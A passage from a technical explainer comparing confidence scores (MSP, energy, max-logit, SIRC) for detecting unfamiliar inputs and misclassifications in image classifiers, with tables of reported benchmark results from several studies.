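| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 26.82% | 19.14% | 93.07% | 96.09% |
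| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 79.82% | 58.35% | 75.10% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 70.87% | 65.46% | 81.45% | 84.84% |

Both scores improve, but MSP improves more and overtakes energy on both datasets by both measures. Accuracy hardly changes (94.75% before and 94.69% after on CIFAR-10).

The temperature complicates the comparison, because Wei and colleagues computed energy with *T* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and *T* = 0.01 on CIFAR-100 after training with LogitNorm. At *T* = 0.1, a ten-class energy score is at most 0.23 above the max logit, so max-logit would probably have performed about as well as energy, although they didn't test it. The logits were so small that MSP ranked images largely by the largest logit's lead over the average, as it does at a high temperature. The logit vectors for CIFAR-10 images had an average length of 1.48, and ten logits with that length can't give an MSP above 0.35.

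Small logits alone don't explain the improvement. Wei and colleagues also trained a network with ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the length of the logits:

| Training | Average length, CIFAR-10 | Average length, house numbers | FPR95 of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.52% |
| Length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.62% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.65% |

The penalty shrank the logits of both kinds of image and made detection worse. With LogitNorm, the logit vectors of CIFAR-10 images were three times as long as those of house numbers, compared with 1.2 times for cross-entropy. This difference in length can help all three scores, including MSP. It is less clear why the difference appears, because the LogitNorm loss doesn't depend on the length.

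### Energy fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues proposed training the energy score directly, by continuing to train an already trained classifier with extra outlier images and adding a penalty with two margins to the usual loss. Suppose the margins are energy scores of 20 for familiar images and 5 for outliers. A familiar image that scores below 20 is penalized by the square of the shortfall, and an outlier that scores above 5 by the square of the excess. Before a weighting factor is applied, a familiar image at 17 and an outlier at 8 each incur a penalty of 9, while a familiar image at 22 incurs none.

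Unlike the changes to the targets described above, this penalty acts directly on the common level. Adding 3 to every logit of the familiar image at 17 removes its penalty without changing the cross-entropy, so in principle the network can satisfy both parts of the loss at once.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Liu and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 3.32% for energy fine-tuning and 8.53% for Outlier Exposure. The two methods differ in both training and score, so this result doesn't show that energy is the better score. Testing that would require computing energy and MSP on the same fine-tuned network.

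Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what energy fine-tuning would learn if it minimised its expected loss exactly. With the margins above, the energy score of an input would be

5 + 15 · P(ID)

where P(ID) is the probability that the input comes from the familiar data and not from the training outliers. This increases with P(ID), so energy would rank inputs exactly as an ideal two-way classifier of familiar images and outliers does. Their proof uses the freedom in the common level: start with logits that give the correct class probabilities, then add whatever constant produces the desired energy score.

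The identity extends this result to the other scores. MSP would be the probability of the most likely class given that the input is familiar, so it would contain no direct information about the outliers. Max-logit would mostly follow the energy score, because with ten classes the two scores differ by at most 2.30, while the margins are 15 apart.

Outlier Exposure puts its information about outliers into MSP instead. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that its ideal MSP is

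1/*n* + P(ID) · (probability of the likeliest class if the input is ID − 1/*n*)

They illustrate the consequence with a classifier trained to identify which country issued a one-euro coin, using poker chips as outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side should give every country an equal probability. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to give the same output for a poker chip, so MSP can't distinguish the chip from that side of the coin. An ideal two-way classifier can, and so could an ideal fine-tuned energy score.

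In practice, neither method was consistently better when Bitterwolf and colleagues compared them on a wider range of OOD sets. These are average FPR95s, using energy after energy fine-tuning and MSP after Outlier Exposure:

| Training data | Outliers | Energy fine-tuning | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 9.01% | 8.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 18.59% | 15.20% |
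| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 32.95% | 34.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 35.91% | 35.03% |

The Tiny Images rows use networks released by the methods' inventors, including Liu and colleagues, so the large advantage in the original paper doesn't carry over to these OOD sets. The OpenImages rows are a less fair comparison, because energy fine-tuning added only ten rounds of training to an already trained classifier, while Outlier Exposure trained with outliers from the start.

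The choice of outliers mattered most for near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, energy fine-tuning had an AUROC of 93.81% with Tiny Images as outliers but 76.90% with OpenImages. MSP on a plain classifier trained without outliers reached 89.61%. A two-way classifier trained with OpenImages did even worse on CIFAR-100, at 68.34%, as one might expect if energy fine-tuning learns much the same distinction. The CIFAR pictures came from Tiny Images, so a network may recognise OpenImages outliers by traits of the collection that are unrelated to whether a class is new.

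## Abstaining on mistakes as well as on unfamiliar inputs

In most of the tests so far, a detector gets credit for accepting a familiar image even if the classifier labels it wrongly. A system that abstains should reject such images too. If a skin lesion classifier calls a melanoma harmless, the patient may go untreated, however closely the photograph resembles the training data.

Selective classification withholds the answers most likely to be wrong. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

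Suppose a classifier labels five familiar photographs. Ranked from the highest score to the lowest, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against the second. The area under it (AURC) is roughly the average of the last column, here 19.7%, and lower is better. A perfect score would rank both wrong answers last, for an AURC of 13%, while a random order would give 40% on average. Even a perfect score has an AURC above zero unless the classifier makes no mistakes, so Cattelan and Silva rescale the AURC to be 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a random one. The rescaled AURC in the example is (19.7 − 13)/(40 − 13), or about 0.25.

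### Why MSP should be better at catching mistakes

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that no score can beat MSP at separating right answers from wrong ones if each input's MSP equals the true chance that the classifier's answer is right. Their proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the best way to do this is to rank each input by how common it is among the right answers, divided by how common it is among the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is a constant times MSP/(1 − MSP), which rises with MSP.

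The condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only requires that 80% of the answers with an MSP of 0.8 are right. Some of those answers could still be more likely to be right than others, and another score might identify which ones.

Max-logit and energy also depend on the common level of the logits, which may say nothing about whether the answer is right. Compare inputs B and C with a copy of C whose logits are all 5 higher:

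| Logits | MSP | Max-logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: (5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.980 | 5 | 5.020 |
| C plus 5: (10, 5, 5, 5) | 0.980 | 10 | 10.020 |
| B: (4, 4, 4, 4) | 0.25 | 4 | 5.386 |

If the MSPs are accurate, the first two answers are equally likely to be right, yet max-logit and energy rank the second far above the first. Energy also ranks B above C, so a threshold between their scores would accept an answer with a 25% chance of being right and reject one with a 98% chance. The identity implies that when two inputs have the same max logit, energy ranks the one whose answer is less likely to be right higher.

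When some inputs are OOD, MSP can't accurately estimate the chance of a right answer for every input. Any answer about an image from a new class is wrong, but MSP is always at least 1/*n*. As described earlier, the chance of a right answer is now the chance that the input is ID times the chance that the answer is right if it is ID.

Max-logit would therefore rank inputs perfectly if MSP were accurate for ID inputs and energy equalled log P(ID) plus a constant. But energy has no upper limit, so greater familiarity keeps raising the max-logit score even when an image is already clearly familiar.

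### Mistakes on familiar images

Cattelan and Silva compared scores on their 84 ImageNet networks. Plain max-logit didn't beat MSP by more than 0.01 in normalised AURC on any of them. These are the results for two networks, the first of which they chose because its MSP was known to be unusually bad at detecting errors:

| Network | MSP | Max-logit | Max-logit after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
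| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 0.440 | 0.768 | 0.169 |
| VGG16 | 0.184 | 0.338 | 0.202 |

The normalisation subtracts the average logit from every logit, then divides by

(|z₁|^*p* + … + |zₙ|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

where the logits are those left after the subtraction. The power *p* is the value that gives the lowest AURC on a set of labelled images kept aside for this purpose. Normalisation therefore removes the common level and the overall size of the logits, which are what plain max-logit was supposed to preserve.

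Tuned scores of this kind clearly improved on MSP in 58 of the 84 networks. With MSP, EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate never fell below 5%, however many answers it withheld. With a tuned score, it could classify 55.3% of the images at an error rate of 2%. Cattelan and Silva think such networks give too much probability to the least likely classes, and suspect that training with softened labels is the cause. A large *p* helps because the divisor then depends mostly on the logits furthest from the average.

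The gap between the two largest logits also improved on MSP in many of these networks, without any tuning. Heng and Soh found that it generally did better in their tests too, which focused on familiar classes in altered images. Like MSP, the gap doesn't depend on the logits' common level. So MSP isn't always the best score for catching mistakes, but the scores that beat it here don't do so by taking that level into account.

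### Familiar classes in unfamiliar forms

An abstaining system can accept an unusual image if its classifier labels it correctly. In model-specific OOD detection, as in Wang and colleagues' measure, the images to reject are those the classifier gets wrong, which always include images of new classes.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues for judging detectors by the classifier's own errors in this way, because researchers can't agree on how much an image must change before it becomes an outlier. The study compared MSP with max-logit, but not with energy, on small convolutional networks and a pretrained vision transformer. These are some of the AURCs with CIFAR-100 as the training data:

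| Test images | CNN, MSP | CNN, max-logit | ViT, MSP | ViT, max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0% | 8.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| New kinds within familiar classes | 23.0% | 23.3% | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Noise, blur and other corruptions | 28.9% | 31.2% | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 31.2% | 31.8% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| New classes: house numbers | 53.3% | 54.4% | 45.6% | 45.2% |

(For the second row, the researchers trained on CIFAR-100's broader classes and held back one narrow class from each. For the last two, they left out the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, so those rows measure only how well the scores separate right answers from new classes.)

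MSP does better in the first three rows, where the classes are familiar. The results are mixed on new classes. With Tiny ImageNet as the new classes, the convolutional network's AURC was 32.1% for MSP and 27.0% for max-logit, a much larger gain for max-logit than any in the table.

Rounding could have reversed some of these results. The study computed MSP in 64-bit arithmetic. On its BREEDS dataset of ImageNet photographs, the transformer's AURC was 0.19% for MSP and 0.35% for max-logit. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, MSP's AURC would have been 0.46%, and max-logit would have looked better.

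Normalised max-logit also works on corrupted images. Cattelan and Silva tested a ResNet-50 that was 80.8% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs and 58.9% accurate on corrupted ones. To get back to 80.8% by abstaining, the model could answer 52.3% of the corrupted images using MSP and 58.6% using normalised max-logit, even though they had tuned *p* only on clean images.

### Rejecting mistakes and OOD images together

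*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) combined the two tasks. It divided the inputs into ID images that the model classifies correctly, ID images that it misclassifies, and OOD images. The system should accept the first group and reject the other two.

Xia and Bouganis trained three convolutional networks five times each on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and also tested two public networks trained on all 1,000 classes. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct answers from each group that the system should reject. The OOD results are averages over nine datasets for the 200-class networks and seven for the public ones. SIRC is their own method.

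| Network | To reject | MSP | Energy | Max-logit | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 200 classes | Mistakes | 90.41% | 82.05% | 83.21% | 90.43% |
| | OOD | 91.00% | 92.06% | 92.33% | 92.56% |
| MobileNetV2, 200 classes | Mistakes | 89.64% | 81.87% | 83.14% | 89.67% |
| | OOD | 91.54% | 91.68% | 92.08% | 91.78% |
| DenseNet-121, 200 classes | Mistakes | 90.30% | 82.12% | 83.28% | 90.20% |
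| | OOD | 91.44% | 90.92% | 91.34% | 92.81% |
| ResNetV2-101, 1,000 classes | Mistakes | 86.35% | 74.68% | 77.25% | 86.31% |
| | OOD | 89.16% | 89.41% | 90.24% | 92.89% |
| DenseNet-121, 1,000 classes | Mistakes | 86.11% | 76.13% | 77.97% | 85.97% |
| | OOD | 88.81% | 91.47% | 91.62% | 90.05% |

MSP is best at detecting mistakes, followed by max-logit and then energy, as the identity suggests. Energy scores 8 to 12 points below MSP. On OOD images, the gain over MSP is at most 2.7 points for energy and 2.8 for max-logit.

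These results also help explain energy's good FPR95s in many ordinary OOD tests. Of every 100 familiar images, the 200-class ResNet-50 classifies about 81 correctly and 19 incorrectly. An ordinary OOD test sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 of these images, including at least 14 that were misclassified. MSP gives misclassified images low scores, so it needs a low threshold, which lets in more OOD images. Energy can use a stricter threshold because it gives misclassified images higher scores.

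That advantage shrinks if the detector only has to accept 95% of the right answers. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, energy then accepts 31.7% of the OOD images and MSP accepts 33.2%. Xia and Bouganis conclude that energy's better OOD detection in this case came from moving wrong answers closer to right ones, not from moving OOD images further away.

### How many inputs are unfamiliar?

Which score is best for the combined task depends on how many OOD images the system receives. For the 200-class ResNet-50, we can estimate where max-logit overtakes MSP from Xia and Bouganis' results at the threshold that accepts 95% of right answers:

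| Score | Mistakes accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Max-logit | 65.2% | 34.2% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |

Max-logit accepts about 2.5 more mistakes than MSP for every 100 familiar images, but about 9 fewer OOD images for every 100 OOD images. It therefore accepts fewer mistakes and OOD images in total when there are more than about 27 OOD images per 100 familiar ones. For energy, the figure is about 42. If accepting an OOD image is twice as bad as accepting a mistake, both figures halve.

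These estimates assume that the OOD images come equally from all nine sets, which include random noise and pictures of tissue samples. If all the OOD images came from the set whose classes are most similar to the training data, max-logit and energy would never match MSP, because both accept more of those images.

The break-even point also depends on the threshold. AUROC covers all thresholds, and the AUROC for the whole task is the average of the two AUROCs in the earlier table, weighted by the numbers of mistakes and OOD images. On the ResNet-50, max-logit has a higher overall AUROC than MSP only when there are more than about 103 OOD images per 100 familiar ones. On the 200-class DenseNet-121, MSP is ahead on both tasks, so its overall AUROC is higher whatever the proportion of OOD images.

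Xia and Bouganis varied the proportion of unfamiliar inputs and the weight given to each kind of mistake, and found that energy was often worse than MSP over most of the range. Someone deploying a classifier can decide how much each kind of mistake matters, but usually doesn't know how many unfamiliar inputs to expect.

### How SIRC combines two scores

SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination) keeps MSP's ability to catch mistakes and adds a second score, *s*, that helps to detect OOD images:

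SIRC = −(1 − MSP) · [1 + exp(−*b*(*s* − *a*))]

The practitioner computes *s* for a set of familiar images, then sets *a* to three standard deviations below the average of *s* and *b* to 1 divided by the standard deviation of *s*. When *s* is high, the exponential nearly vanishes and SIRC ranks images by MSP. When *s* is unusually low, the factor in square brackets grows and the image's score drops.

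For an image with an MSP of 0.98, SIRC is −0.021 if *s* is average, −0.040 if *s* is three standard deviations below average, and −0.42 if it is six below. An image with an average *s* and an MSP of 0.60 would also score about −0.42. Raising *s* can't bring the first image's score above −0.020.

Max-logit has no such limit. By the identity, it adds energy and log MSP with equal weights, so one extra unit of energy always makes up for an MSP 2.7 times lower. An input with logits (14, 14, 14, 14) therefore outranks input A, the confident "cat". Under SIRC, its MSP of 0.25 would keep its combined score at −0.75 or below, whatever the second score was.

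Xia and Bouganis rejected plain weighted sums because any weight large enough to help much with OOD images makes the score worse at catching mistakes. Max-logit is such a sum, and its results in their table show the same trade-off.

SIRC's second score is meant to separate OOD images from familiar ones without indicating whether an answer is right. Energy doesn't fit, since its AUROC on mistakes is well above 50%. SIRC instead uses either the total size of the network's features or the "residual", the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. The SIRC results in the table use MSP and the residual (with its sign reversed, so that higher means more familiar). This version is better than MSP at detecting OOD images on all five networks and at most 0.14 points worse at detecting mistakes.

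SIRC also performs well when the second score fails. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone had an AUROC of 38% with the ResNet-50, worse than guessing, but SIRC's AUROC was still 95.5%, compared with 95.8% for MSP. The ViM score, which subtracts a multiple of the residual from energy, wrongly accepted 44.6% of the frames at the 95% threshold, compared with 14.2% for energy alone.

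SIRC isn't always best at detecting OOD images. On the 1,000-class DenseNet-121, max-logit's OOD AUROC is 1.6 points higher than SIRC's, but max-logit's AUROC on mistakes is 8 points lower.

### Two thresholds

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) keep the two scores separate, and their system answers only if an OOD score passes one threshold and a confidence score passes another. They suggest, for example, energy as the OOD score and MSP as the confidence score. With an energy threshold of 4 and an MSP threshold of 0.5, such a system would accept input C and reject (14, 14, 14, 14). No single max-logit threshold can do this, because C has the lower max logit.

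They measure success with an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly labelled with the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. Their metric, DS-F1, is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test data. It can't be lower than the best result for either score alone, because setting one threshold low enough to accept everything leaves only the other in effect. Part of the advantage of using two scores is therefore built into the metric. In practice, developers have to choose the thresholds in advance, often without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

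On the OpenOOD benchmark, Li and colleagues found that adding an OOD score to MSP helped noticeably with far-OOD images but only marginally with near-OOD ones. This agrees with Xia and Bouganis' earlier finding that energy could beat MSP on the combined task when the OOD images were clearly different from the training classes, but not when they were similar.

Judging the two tasks together can also change which classifier looks best. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 normally and another with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but MSP was worse at detecting its mistakes than those of the ordinary network. The ordinary network scored better on the combined measures.
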